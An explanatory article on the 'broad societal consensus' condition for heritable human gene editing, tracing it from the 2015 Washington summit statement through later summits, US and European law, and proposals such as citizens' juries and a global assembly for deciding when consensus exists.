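# The "broad societal consensus" condition on heritable gene editing, from the 2015 summit to the 2025 superintelligence statement

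## What heritable genome editing is and how it was governed before December 2015

Heritable human genome editing (heritable editing) means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos to start a pregnancy. The resulting child would carry the change throughout the body and could pass it on. Documents from the 2010s often call this "clinical use of germline editing", the germline being eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, and early embryos. In December 2015, the invited experts who had planned an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. Later committees and summits still judged it too early to proceed, but changed the conditions for doing so. In 2025, the signatories of a statement on superintelligence (AI that would significantly outperform all humans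 on essentially all cognitive tasks) asked for a prohibition with two similar conditions.

### How CRISPR-Cas9 changes DNA

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. People have two copies, one from each parent, and each is about three billion pairs of chemical letters long. Biologists could alter genomes long before 2012, but the work was slow. The older tools used a protein to find their place in the genome, so biologists had to engineer a new protein for each new target.

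CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers adapted from a defense that bacteria use against viruses, replaced that work with a short piece of RNA. The RNA contains about twenty letters that pair with a matching stretch of DNA and bring an enzyme, Cas9, to that spot. Cas9 cuts both strands. The cell's own enzymes then repair the break, and the repair is what produces the edit. Most often they rejoin the loose ends and lose or add a few letters on the way, which tends to disable the gene. Less often they copy the missing stretch from a template, and if the researcher has supplied a template with a different spelling, the new spelling ends up in the gene. So breaking a gene is fairly easy and correcting one is hard, because the researcher chooses the cut but has much less control over the repair. (Newer versions of the tool, which appeared from 2016, can change single letters without cutting both strands.)

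Editing a patient differs from editing an embryo mainly in who is affected by a mistake. Somatic editing changes body cells of a living patient. Doctors can take out blood or bone marrow cells, edit them in a dish, check the result and return them, as the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) explains. They can also inject the editing tool into the bloodstream or an organ, where it may miss its target cells or, in a bad case, reach eggs or sperm. Either way, the patient can usually consent, and the change is not meant to be inherited. Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023.

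A one-cell embryo develops into every tissue in the body, including eggs and sperm. It cannot give consent, and nobody can check all of its cells, because testing a cell means removing and destroying it.

Three technical risks come up in nearly every later document.

Off-target changes are edits at places other than the intended one. They can occur because Cas9 sometimes cuts DNA that only resembles the target. According to the National Academies committee, many of these changes have no noticeable effect, while others do damage, depending on where they fall. A laboratory can check blood cells for them before treatment. Checking an embryo is harder because a biopsy takes only a handful of cells, and each cell yields very little DNA to read.

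Mosaicism means that only some of the embryo's cells have the edit, or that different cells have different edits. It happens when Cas9 is still cutting after the embryo has begun to divide. Mosaicism makes a biopsy less reliable, because the sampled cells may be correctly edited while the ones that go on to form the liver or the blood are not.

The third risk is that the intended change has unforeseen effects. An edit can go exactly as planned and still cause harm because the gene also did something else. The standard example is the sickle-cell variant. Two copies cause a severe disease, but one copy gives considerable protection against malaria, so whether removing it helps a person depends partly on where that person will live. Better laboratory technique reduces the first two risks, but reducing the third requires knowledge about genes and, for heritable changes, about people and environments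 several generations away.

### Preimplantation genetic testing and the couples it leaves out

Mutations in single genes cause thousands of inherited diseases, and most couples at risk of passing one on already have a way to avoid it. In preimplantation genetic testing, a clinic creates several embryos by IVF, removes a few cells from each, tests the cells, and transfers only an unaffected embryo.

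If both partners carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two, as in cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. Among five embryos, the chance that at least one is unaffected is 1 − (1/4)^5, or about 99.9 percent. If one partner has a single copy of a variant that is harmful on its own, as in Huntington's disease, the risk per embryo is one half, and the chance falls to 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 percent. Real couples have a lower chance of having an unaffected child, since many embryos never implant and some couples produce only one or two.

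A few couples cannot have an unaffected embryo, however many they make. Either both partners have the same recessive disease, so neither has a healthy copy of the gene, or one partner has two copies of a variant that causes disease even in a single copy. Other people could use embryo testing but object to discarding affected embryos, and the National Academies committee counted them among those for whom editing might be the most acceptable option. The committee still expected editing to be too rare, for the foreseeable future, to change how common these diseases are.

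Editing also poses a problem for couples who have some healthy embryos. It has to happen at about the one-cell stage, before anyone can tell which embryos are affected. A couple who both carry a cystic fibrosis mutation would therefore expose all their embryos to the risks of editing, including the three in four that needed no repair. This objection does not apply to couples with no healthy embryos, so they became the central case in later proposals. Even these couples can adopt or use donated eggs or sperm. Editing would let them have a healthy child genetically related to both parents, and much of the ethical argument is about how much risk to that child the benefit can justify.

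### The rules already in place

The closest thing to international law on heritable genome editing is the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine that the Council of Europe (a body of European states, separate from the European Union) opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows modification of the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A cancer treatment that accidentally alters a patient's sperm therefore does not breach the article, but heritable editing does. States can amend the treaty, but Article 13 sets no condition, such as safety or public approval, that would end the ban. The treaty binds only the states that ratified it, and neither the United Kingdom nor Germany ever signed.

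Both countries had their own bans anyway. Germany made altering the genetic information of a human germline cell a crime in 1990, with up to five years in prison. British law bars clinics from placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman. Parliament approved one exception in February 2015, for replacing faulty mitochondria. These structures produce the cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, which mothers pass on. Canada has had a criminal ban since 2004. China's health ministry issued rules in 2003 against using genetically altered embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. Elsewhere the law was often vague or silent. Most of the bans predate CRISPR, and legislators gave up little by forbidding something no one could yet do.

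No federal statute in the United States makes heritable editing a crime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over genetically altered embryos intended for pregnancy, and anyone who wants to run a trial must apply to it first. Ordinarily the trial may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Congress blocked this process with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, which became law on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the Washington summit.

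The U.S. Congress barred the FDA from using its funds even to acknowledge an application for a trial that involves heritable changes to an embryo. Under the 2026 version of the ban, section 734 of the agriculture and FDA spending act, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". This wording keeps the thirty-day review period from starting. If the FDA only had to stay silent, the thirty days would run out and the trial could start.

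The text creates no crime and does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, so Origin Genomics, a New York startup described in a report by Stein (2026), can test its methods for repairing defective genes. People still tend to describe it as a ban on the editing itself, as in NPR's headline for Stein's report, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, and a summary of the 2027 spending bill on the site of the Western Caucus, a group of House members. The distinction makes little practical difference for prospective parents, because a clinic that started a pregnancy without the FDA's permission would still be breaking federal drug law.

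The rider was still in force in early December 2026, but Congress has to renew it with each year's funding. When Congress failed to finish the 2027 spending bills on time, it passed a stopgap law that continues the 2026 funding under the same conditions until 11 December 2026 at the latest (Congressional Record, 2026). The House's 2027 bill has the same provision, again numbered 734, according to the FDA lawyers Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought the most likely next step was another stopgap, probably into February or March. If it follows the pattern of the last one, the rider will continue with it.

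Members of Congress vote on the rider as part of a larger package, so eleven years of renewals don't amount to eleven considered judgments on heritable editing. In the 2026 act, the neighboring sections cover vegetables in school breakfasts and food-safety rules for wine grapes. Congress came closest to a separate decision in 2019, when a House subcommittee dropped the rider and the full committee restored it within weeks.

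### The first months of 2015

In January 2015 nobody had published an attempt to edit a human embryo, but rumors of one were circulating among researchers. On 24 January Jennifer Doudna, one of the developers of CRISPR-Cas9, brought together a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. Two of them, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set their own safety rules for the first experiments in splicing DNA between species.

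The first public call for restraint came from people outside that meeting. In *Nature* on 12 March, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors published a comment titled "Don't edit the human germ line", asking scientists to hold off voluntarily in both the laboratory and the clinic. They cited safety and argued that embryo testing already served most couples, but they also feared that public anger over edited babies would extend to somatic treatments. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing somatic treatments, so he had a commercial stake in keeping the two separate in the public's mind, though that does not make the worry unreasonable.

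A week later, *Science* published the Napa group's recommendations. Baltimore, Doudna and their co-authors strongly discouraged any clinical attempt at heritable editing, even in countries where it might be legal, while scientific and governmental organizations discussed the implications. Unlike Lanphier's group, they encouraged laboratory research. They also called for an international meeting. They made discussion a condition but did not require it to end in agreement. The demand for consensus came only with the December statement.

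The rumored experiment appeared on 18 April in the journal *Protein & Cell*. Junjiu Huang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had tried to edit the gene behind beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. They used embryos that two sperm had fertilized, which cannot develop into a baby. They injected 86 embryos, of which 71 survived, and tested 54 of the survivors. Cas9 had cut the gene in 28, and only four of those had taken up the new sequence from the template. In seven others the cells had copied from a similar gene nearby, which introduced the wrong letters. The four successes were mosaic, and the team also found off-target cuts, so the first published attempt showed two of the three risks. Huang called the method too immature for normal embryos. Because the abnormal embryos may have behaved worse than healthy ones would, the figures were weak evidence about how well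 the technique could eventually work, but they were good evidence that nobody should be using it in a clinic in 2015.

Within two weeks Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, repeated that the agency would not fund gene editing in human embryos. He wrote that people had "almost universally" viewed altering the germline for clinical purposes as a line not to be crossed. He cited no survey or vote. Two years later the National Academies committee more cautiously described it as a line that "many have viewed as ethically inviolable".

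Statements from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the International Society for Stem Cell Research and others followed during the year. The US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine convened the meeting that the Napa group had asked for, jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society. All four are national academies, learned societies of scientists and doctors that advise governments. The two American academies and the Royal Society elect their own members for their scientific work, while the Chinese academy is a state institution that also runs research institutes. None of the four can pass a law, license a clinic or punish a doctor. Their influence comes from their expertise, their access to officials, and the weight that journals, funders and universities give to their recommendations.

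Even the academies can lose sight of that limit. The 2017 National Academies committee wrote that "all three nations embraced" the summit statement's call for more research, further deliberation on heritable changes and continued public discussion. The footnote to that sentence cites a joint statement by the four presidents of the academies that had convened the summit, and no government had signed it.

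## The 2015 Washington summit statement and its two conditions

Neither the organizing committee that wrote the summit statement nor the academies behind it had the power to make law. An advisory group to the two American academies had first considered an ordinary expert study. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Responding to CRISPR/Cas9*, the group thought the public and policymakers would not wait a year or more for a committee to finish its work, so it chose to hold a large meeting and appointed people to plan it. David Baltimore, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had been at Napa in January, chaired the organizing committee.

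### Twelve signatories and three days

The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) prints the full statement and lists its twelve signers with their job titles. Ten were scientists. Four of these, Baltimore, Paul Berg, Jennifer Doudna and George Daley, a stem cell physician at Boston Children's Hospital, had already signed the Napa group's paper in March. Eric Lander ran the Broad Institute, a genomics center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Robin Lovell-Badge headed a division of stem cell biology at the Francis Crick Institute in London, Adrian Thrasher was a professor of children's immunology at University College London, and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker was an emeritus professor in Munich. Duanqing Pei and Qi Zhou held senior posts at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Guangzhou and Beijing. The other two signers were Françoise Baylis, a philosopher and bioethicist at Dalhousie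 University in Canada, and Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin. None of the twelve signed as a patient, a disability advocate, a religious leader or an elected official.

The committee was gathering information by 5 October, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *International Summit on Human Gene Editing* (2015), about two months before its members met in Washington. The members told the public only that they had reached their conclusions "after three days of thoughtful discussion", without describing the drafting. The agenda in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *International Summit on Human Gene Editing* (2015) lists the last morning session on 3 December, about regulation, at 10:45 and Baltimore's closing session at 1:30 that afternoon. The members probably had most of the wording before the final speakers began, though they may have written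 it very quickly.

About 500 people attended the summit and 3,000 more watched online, according to Baylis's *Altered Inheritance* (2019). They did not vote on the text. The committee was asking for agreement across society, but the organizers had not designed the summit to produce agreement among the participants, as Darnovsky (2015) notes in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*. Knoepfler (2015), in *Perspectives*, a biologist's account of the meeting, reports no sense of a consensus in the hall even on whether to have a moratorium.

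### The germline paragraph, clause by clause

The statement has four numbered conclusions. In the first, the committee wrote that laboratory research should go ahead, including on embryos, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. An audience member asked Baltimore whether Junjiu Huang's embryo experiment in Guangzhou fell within this rule. He said it did, because he believed the team had followed Chinese norms, according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. The second conclusion leaves somatic treatments to the regulators who already handle gene therapy. The third covers heritable editing, and the fourth is a request for an international forum.

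The paragraph on heritable editing begins with six concerns. Two are technical: inaccurate or incomplete edits, and harms that nobody can predict across all human genes and environments. The others are duties to the child and its descendants, the difficulty of removing a change once it has spread, the danger that enhancements will deepen inequality or be used to coerce people, and the morality of deliberately altering human evolution. Laboratory work can reduce the technical risks but cannot settle the other four concerns, which is presumably why the committee wanted a condition that better experiments alone would not satisfy.

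The committee then called any clinical use of germline editing "irresponsible" unless and until two conditions held. The safety condition was that "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", and the consensus condition was that "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The committee attached no penalty to the word "irresponsible," but the judgment could still influence funders and journal editors. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, told the summit that his group had already rejected papers on germline editing for technical weaknesses, breaking local rules, or both. A doctor with private funding and a willing clinic, however, could proceed without publishing in a journal.

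"Until" by itself would suggest that the conditions will eventually be met, but "unless" allows for the possibility that they never are. Both conditions have to hold, so neither strong public support nor excellent safety data is enough on its own. The committee stated only that the conditions were necessary, not that heritable editing would be responsible once they were met, although most readers will take "until" that way.

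A footnote defines "clinical use" to include clinical research as well as therapy, so the conditions apply even to the first trial. This makes the safety condition much stricter than the usual rule in medicine. Regulators normally allow a trial when the risks look acceptable, and the trial then tests whether the treatment is safe and effective. The committee wanted those questions settled before any trial, when the only evidence would come from animals and from embryos in a dish. Read literally, the condition could never be met, because no mouse study can show how an edited person will fare at sixty.

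The safety condition leaves room for some uncertainty, because safety and efficacy issues are to be resolved through "appropriate understanding and balancing of risks, potential benefits, and alternatives". The alternatives include preimplantation genetic testing, so a proposal to edit embryos for a couple who already have healthy ones would have trouble passing. But the committee did not give a maximum rate of off-target changes or say how many animals researchers should study first. Baylis calls safety and efficacy "threshold concepts", meaning that at some point an authority has to decide that the technology is safe enough to justify a trial. A reader of Knoepfler's blog asked how anyone could prove the safety of germline editing, and whether the summit had defined it.

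The consensus condition concerns "the proposed application", so each use needs its own agreement. Public support for preventing Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, would not meet the condition for editing to lower the risk of Alzheimer's, let alone to make children taller. Two members of the committee later disagreed about what else the consensus had to cover. In *Genome editing*, a talk at the 2018 summit, Daley described the aim as consensus on "which indications would be most appropriate", meaning the diseases or other purposes for which doctors would use editing. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, took the question to include whether to edit the germline at all. When she quoted the committee's phrase about "acceptable uses", she inserted "[if any]".

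The wording is closer to Daley's reading, since someone has to propose an application before anyone can judge it. Baylis can point to the word "unless" and to the concern about altering human evolution, which applies to every use. A society that rejected every application one by one would reach the same result it could have reached by starting with Baylis's question. Daley and Baylis disagree about where discussion should begin, and people who begin with a list of diseases have already partly assumed that at least one will qualify.

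The committee also left unclear whose consensus it meant. In the fourth conclusion it wrote that each nation has the authority to regulate within its borders but that all nations share the human genome. On the second day, Indira Nath of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences had argued that common rules would discourage people from traveling abroad for treatments forbidden at home, while Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Houston, had argued that countries could learn from one another's different rules. The committee sided with Nath and asked countries to harmonize their regulations. It did not address what should happen if one country's citizens agree on a use that people elsewhere reject.

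The statement also requires regulatory oversight, in a separate sentence beginning "Moreover". This requirement is easy to overlook because it is outside the two numbered conditions, and Baylis describes the framework as having two parts. It was the only requirement that existing institutions could meet, since countries such as the United States had drug regulators. Two weeks after the statement, Congress passed the rider that stops the FDA from reviewing applications for heritable gene editing, so American clinics could no longer obtain the oversight the committee had asked for.

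The committee found that the criteria "have not been met for any proposed clinical use" and gave three reasons. Researchers had not explored the safety issues adequately, the cases of most compelling benefit were few, and many nations banned heritable gene editing. Only the last reason relates to what society thinks.

Legal bans on germline editing are thin evidence of public opinion. Most predate CRISPR, so they reflect what governments thought in 1990 or 1997 better than what citizens thought in 2015. A ban is still a reason to doubt that a country's people agree on going ahead, and the Council of Europe's bioethics committee restated the Oviedo Convention's prohibition during the summit. But the summit's organizing committee mentioned no opinion survey or public consultation, and it didn't explain whether repealing a ban would count as evidence of consensus.

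The paragraph ends with the advice that "the clinical use of germline editing should be revisited on a regular basis" as knowledge advances and "societal views evolve". The committee did not say how often this should happen or who should do it. Daley suggested in 2018 that the second summit was the chance to revisit the question.

### Why the committee avoided "ban" and "moratorium"

Baltimore read the statement aloud and said the committee had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium". BuzzFeed's *Limits on Designer Babies* reported that he described the statement as an assessment of where the science stood. When reporters pressed him on a ban, he replied, "That statement is our answer" (Michigan Public, 2015).

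Baylis, writing as an insider, says some members feared that people would mistake a moratorium for a permanent ban or, worse, that it would turn into one. She mentions "political and other reasons" without listing the others. Knoepfler, who wanted a moratorium of several years, had guessed something similar within days of the meeting. He had the impression from their talks that the organizers expected heritable editing to prove useful someday, and a moratorium could be hard to lift. He also thought they might have worried about discouraging laboratory work on embryos, or had failed to agree.

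A commenter on Knoepfler's blog, whom he addressed as Hank, replied that the committee had in effect called for a moratorium, since calling an act irresponsible amounts to telling people not to do it. Hank added that a fixed number of years would have contradicted the committee's reasoning, because safety and consensus cannot be scheduled. Baylis also thinks reporters were right to call the committee's position a moratorium, which she defines as a temporary prohibition.

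They are right on substance, because nobody who accepted the statement could have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo in 2015. The missing word still mattered in practice. When scientists paused some DNA-splicing experiments in the 1970s, everyone could tell when the pause had ended, because researchers met at Asilomar and agreed on rules for resuming. The 2015 committee described the conditions under which proceeding would no longer be irresponsible, but made no provision for anyone to announce that they had been met. Readers were confused from the start. Knoepfler pointed out that a front-page headline in *The New York Times* wrongly reported that the organizers had endorsed a ban, while another news headline suggested that they had approved human genetic modification.

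Some families at the summit thought there was already too much caution. One parent, whose baby had seizures for all six days of its life before dying of a genetic disease, urged the scientists on a panel to "just frickin' do it". Darnovsky, who runs an advocacy group critical of heritable editing, complained by contrast in *The Guardian* that the organizers had not ruled it out. In the biotech press, BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) reported that the organizers had put off outlining standards or setting a timeline. Poston (2015), in *More Questions than Answers at Gene Editing Summit*, was more forgiving and thought the purpose had been to work out which questions to ask, and of whom.

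Little changed for American researchers that week. Scientific American's *All Gene-Editing Research Should Proceed Cautiously, Scientists Conclude* noted that the White House had already said nobody should alter the germline for clinical purposes "at this time". The National Institutes of Health also still refused to fund embryo editing.

### Where the consensus wording came from

The Napa group had not required consensus in March, and neither did Baltimore in his opening address on 1 December, which is in the National Academies' *Commissioned Papers*. He wanted the public to take part in the conversation. He asked how, "if at all", society wanted to use the technology, and then when it would be safe, when it would be therapeutically justified, and when anyone would be justified in using it for enhancement.

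The closest earlier wording to the summit's "broad societal consensus" is in Lander (2015), *Brave New Genome*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that June. Lander wrote that letting scientists make permanent changes to human DNA "is a decision that should require broad societal understanding and consent". He also argued that the medical case for editing embryos "largely evaporates under careful scrutiny", because embryo testing already serves nearly all couples at risk. He disclosed that his institute had filed patents on some of the technology. Six months later he spoke on the summit's first evening, under the title "Limits to Our Understanding", and was one of the twelve who signed the summit statement.

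The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that Lander's phrase influenced the clause. Baylis, who was also on the committee, explains why "moratorium" is missing from the statement but does not credit anyone with the word "consensus". Baltimore, Daley and Baylis have all attributed the condition to the whole committee.

Lander's version also differs from the committee's. In the 2015 article, "consensus" means agreement *against* heritable editing. Lander wrote that Western governments had long agreed not to cross that line, and he thought the coming international talks might turn this into agreement on a ban, with a possible exception for severe single-gene diseases where a couple had no alternative. Society's consent would come later, if scientists ever made a compelling case for reversing the ban. Lander had long favored strict limits. Brave (2003), in *Germline Warfare*, quotes him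 at an MIT conference in 2000 calling talk of improving human DNA "somewhat hubristic" and proposing "an absolute ban".

Under that scheme, a legislature or treaty body shows consent publicly by lifting the ban. The committee kept the demand for society's agreement but dropped the ban, so no repeal could show that people had agreed. The committee may also have made the requirement stricter, because a parliament can consent by a narrow majority on behalf of a divided public, whereas consensus suggests that most opponents have changed their minds or at least stopped objecting.

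### The "ongoing international forum"

The committee's fourth conclusion contained its only proposal for building a consensus. The committee asked the four academies behind the summit to take the lead in creating an "ongoing international forum" to discuss possible clinical uses, help inform national policymakers, write recommendations and guidelines, and promote coordination between countries. It listed thirteen kinds of participants, including scientists, ethicists, patients and their families, people with disabilities, faith leaders, regulators, research funders, industry and members of the public. Judging by their posts, the committee's own members came from only a few of these groups and were mainly scientists, physicians and ethicists.

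The presidents of the academies answered the same day. In the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), they welcomed the call for them "to continue to lead a global discussion" and said they were ready to establish a continuing forum. The committee had asked for a forum that included people with disabilities and faith leaders as well as biologists, but the presidents described a rather different body. They promised to "mobilize the global expertise necessary to help society develop norms" and to give all sections of society an informed basis for decisions. In this description, experts supply the information, and it is less clear what anyone else contributes. Baltimore told the closing session that a series of public meetings would follow, but nobody had yet settled where they would take place, how they would work or who would take part.

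In practice the forum became a conference every few years. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) presents the Hong Kong meeting as part of the academies' commitment to international discussion, and Daley told the audience in Hong Kong that the 2015 request for a forum had led to the meeting. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a host in 2015, was not an organizer of the Hong Kong meeting. The next summit was in 2023. Its first two days were mostly about somatic editing, and the third day added heritable editing, according to the National Academies' *Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2023).

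The fourth summit had a different organizer, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, whose stated aim is to widen the range of questions asked about new biotechnologies. Its program included disability scholars, religious thinkers, artists and civil society advocates. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* describes a far broader range of perspectives than at the first three summits, which science academies ran. The Center is an advocacy group, but the mix of people it describes is close to what the 2015 committee had wanted.

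A conference can report on a debate, but it has no members between meetings to follow public opinion in many countries and decide whether people have come to agree. Meanwhile, researchers could work toward the safety condition in existing laboratories, and the committee encouraged them to do "intensive" research.

The committee asked for a forum with four tasks, but none of them was to declare a consensus. National regulators were to oversee any clinical use, but oversight was a separate requirement from consensus. The committee itself ruled that the criteria were unmet in 2015. However, its job was to plan a single meeting, and it did not name a successor to make the next ruling. It also did not specify a vote, a survey, or a level of support that would establish consensus, or say which groups' objections would be enough to block a use.

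In 2017, Baylis asked how anyone would recognize a broad societal consensus. She wrote that she had no complete answer but was confident that people could work one out if they took the time. In 2019, she wrote that at some point "an authority has to decide" whether society has settled the debate, but she did not identify the authority.

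## What "broad societal consensus" could mean and who could certify it

Anyone ruling on whether a consensus exists must first decide what would count as one. Writers on the 2015 condition have discussed at least five meanings, and the organizing committee did not choose among them. Heritable editing would fail the condition today under some of these meanings and might meet it under others.

| Meaning | Evidence it needs | Who could certify it | Would heritable editing pass in late 2026? |
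| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Everyone's agreement | Nobody, for a whole country | No |
| No remaining objection, or objectors who let the decision stand | Opponents who have had a hearing and stopped resisting | A chair whom all sides accept | No |
| A majority after public deliberation | Votes by citizens who have studied the question | The body that convenes them, if a government recognizes it | For serious disease, perhaps; one small British jury leaned that way |
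| Agreement expressed in legislation | A law that permits the use | A legislature | No |
| A majority in surveys | Repeated polls and an agreed threshold | Pollsters can count, but a government would have to set the threshold | In some countries for serious disease; not for enhancement |

Opponents of heritable editing can therefore cite the 2015 statement's consensus clause to insist on unanimity, while supporters can cite the same clause and point to opinion polls.

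### Unanimity, and objectors who step aside

Critics of the condition often argue against unanimity, which its defenders don't ask for. *Human genome editing* (2020), a paper on how to prevent rogue experiments, concedes that consensus may never come if it means everyone agreeing on everything. It proposes giving people a chance to take part and be heard instead.

More information would not produce unanimity either. As the bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman points out in the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, some people give an embryo the same moral status as a person. They would think it wrong to destroy any embryo that a clinic did not implant, even if the editing method never made a mistake.

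The philosopher John Beatty describes a more workable standard, which Baylis took up in 2017. Under what Beatty calls "no-objection" and "let-stand" rules, a proposal passes when nobody opposes it any longer, or when those who still disagree let it stand as the group's decision. The Navajo practice, for example, is to discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opposition finds it "no longer worthwhile to urge its point of view". Quakers seek unity rather than unanimity, so members don't all have to agree, but they have to discern that the group as a body is being called in a particular direction.

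According to *Michael Sheeran* (2003), a set of reading notes on Sheeran's study of Quaker decisions, the clerk of a Quaker meeting watches for agreement to form and then puts the question. Members reply with phrases such as "I can unite with that". A member who disagrees can abstain, ask the meeting to record the opposition, or declare themselves "unable to unite". They can also say that they disagree but do not wish to stand in the way, which amounts to endorsing the group's action. If there is doubt, the meeting waits.

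A Quaker meeting has an understanding of what agreement sounds like and a person whose job is to recognize it, both of which the 2015 framework lacked. But the members know one another, share a faith and expect to go on making decisions together. In a country of millions, most people never speak on the question, and an official would have to interpret their silence, which might mean that they consent, are bored or have never heard of heritable editing. The Navajo formula is also hard to apply at that scale, since a minority that has given up because nobody listens to it no longer finds it worthwhile to argue either.

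### Baylis's account

Baylis wanted to rule out consensus by exhaustion. Her model in *‘Broad societal consensus’ on human germline editing* (2016) was a peace camp near the Seneca Army Depot in New York State, where thousands of women camped in the summer of 1983 to oppose the deployment of American nuclear missiles in Europe. Their handbook defined consensus as a decision in which nobody felt that others had misunderstood her position or denied it "a proper hearing". Participants had to voice their opinions and help carry out what the group agreed, even if they did not think it was the best decision or were not sure it would work. They could block a decision only for "principled objections".

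On this basis Baylis rejected unanimity as an impossible standard and majority rule as "ethically suspect" for heritable editing. She argued that people who have had a fair hearing and persuaded nobody should recognize that they may be wrong and step back. But she didn't want anyone to give up their moral integrity, and she distinguished compromising from having "been compromised".

She wanted people from around the world to take part in the standing forum that the 2015 committee had asked for, which she thought indispensable to reaching consensus. Scientists there would have a particular duty to act as "honest brokers", the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr.'s term for experts who lay out a wide range of options and leave the choice to others. She worried about scientists who claim only to supply facts while steering policymakers toward a preferred option.

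By 2017, Baylis thought the US National Academies had abandoned her starting question, whether to edit the germline at all. In her reading, their report that year accepted editing for treatment, asked only whether to allow it for enhancement, and replaced the committee's long list of participating groups with an undefined "public". She proposed that people begin learning how to recognize a consensus by studying the methods of communities that already decide this way, including the Navajo, the Quakers and the peace camp.

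The weak point in this account is the exception for principled objections. Most committed opponents of heritable editing have principled objections, about embryos or about the message it sends to disabled people. If they may keep blocking, the decision never passes. Alexandre Erler calls this a "naysayer's veto" in *Editing the Human Genome* (2020), an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. He doubts that such a veto is compatible with democracy and thinks a supermajority is a more plausible reading of "broad societal consensus" than Baylis's.

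Under the camp's handbook, people who block a proposal have to help find an alternative. But no alternative would satisfy a couple who want a genetically related child and cannot have a healthy one without gene editing, so the disagreement would remain.

Baylis, replying to Chapman in a comment for the Hastings Center, did not name the deciding authority either. She wrote that someone would have to "present and defend" the claim of consensus, which puts the burden on whoever wants to proceed. On a blog of the medical journal BMJ, she wrote that civil society, rather than the scientific community, should set limits. But civil society is made up of many organizations, with no single body to certify a consensus.

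### Citizens' juries, a global assembly and an observatory

Public deliberation addresses the problem of silence by choosing some citizens and giving them time to learn, argue and reach a view. It differs from outreach, in which experts explain and the audience listens. In *Public and Stakeholder Engagement in Developing Human Heritable Genome Editing Policies*, Iltis, Hoover and Matthews (2021) insist on that distinction and on one between stakeholders, who have a direct interest, and members of the general public, who may never have thought about the subject.

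They then looked at how the main expert bodies had consulted people. The 2017 National Academies committee held four public meetings with 37 invited speakers. The Nuffield Council, a British bioethics body that reported in 2018, received 320 replies to an online questionnaire, and an international commission that reported in 2020 received 83 replies to its call for evidence. All three bodies largely took it for granted that research toward heritable editing would continue. Consultations like these can bring an overlooked argument to a committee's attention, but they can't establish what a society thinks, because the people who reply are self-selected.

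Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues (2024), in *Governing with public engagement*, describe a more serious American effort. Thirty experts helped the team write scenarios of how genome editing might develop, which the team then used in four forums, in Phoenix, Boston, Waco and online, with 150 people in all. Participants wanted diseases to take priority, especially rare and single-gene ones, and they worried about cost and rogue scientists. Many wanted democratic representation in policy decisions, though some preferred to leave these to qualified experts. The most prominent wish they shared was for a new global governing body.

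The forums collected hopes and concerns, not a verdict, and experts wrote the final recommendations. The participants were a mixed group but not representative of the country, as 46 percent called themselves liberal and 29 percent moderate.

Dutch organizers have moved further away from seeking a verdict. They held 27 "DNA dialogues" between 2019 and 2021 and planned a second series for 2022 to 2026, with special efforts to reach people who rarely attend such events, including those with low trust in science. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organizers want people to "agree and disagree more precisely", rather than reach unanimity or a simple majority. Elected politicians then decide, with a fuller picture of the values involved.

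In September 2022, a British jury of 21 people, all with personal or family experience of genetic conditions, met for four days near Cambridge. They were asked whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions, and a large majority said yes. Because the organizers chose people who knew these conditions at first hand, the vote is better evidence of what affected families might accept than of what the British public thinks. A juror could also support considering a change and still oppose the bill that followed.

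In *Science* in 2020, John Dryzek, a political theorist at the University of Canberra, and a large group of co-authors proposed extending the method to the whole world. Their global citizens' assembly would bring together at least 100 people from different countries, none of them professionals or campaigners in the field, and national juries would also meet. Two of the co-authors, Dianne Nicol and Simon Niemeyer, also wrote about citizen engagement in national policy, with colleagues, in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* (2023). Barlevy and colleagues cite the assembly as an example of global deliberation but report no verdict from it.

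A global assembly of 100 people would have one member for about every 80 million people, so a country the size of Canada might have no member. The assembly could show whether people with very different beliefs can agree once they have time and good information. But it could not bind governments, and a government that disliked the result could object that none of its citizens had taken part.

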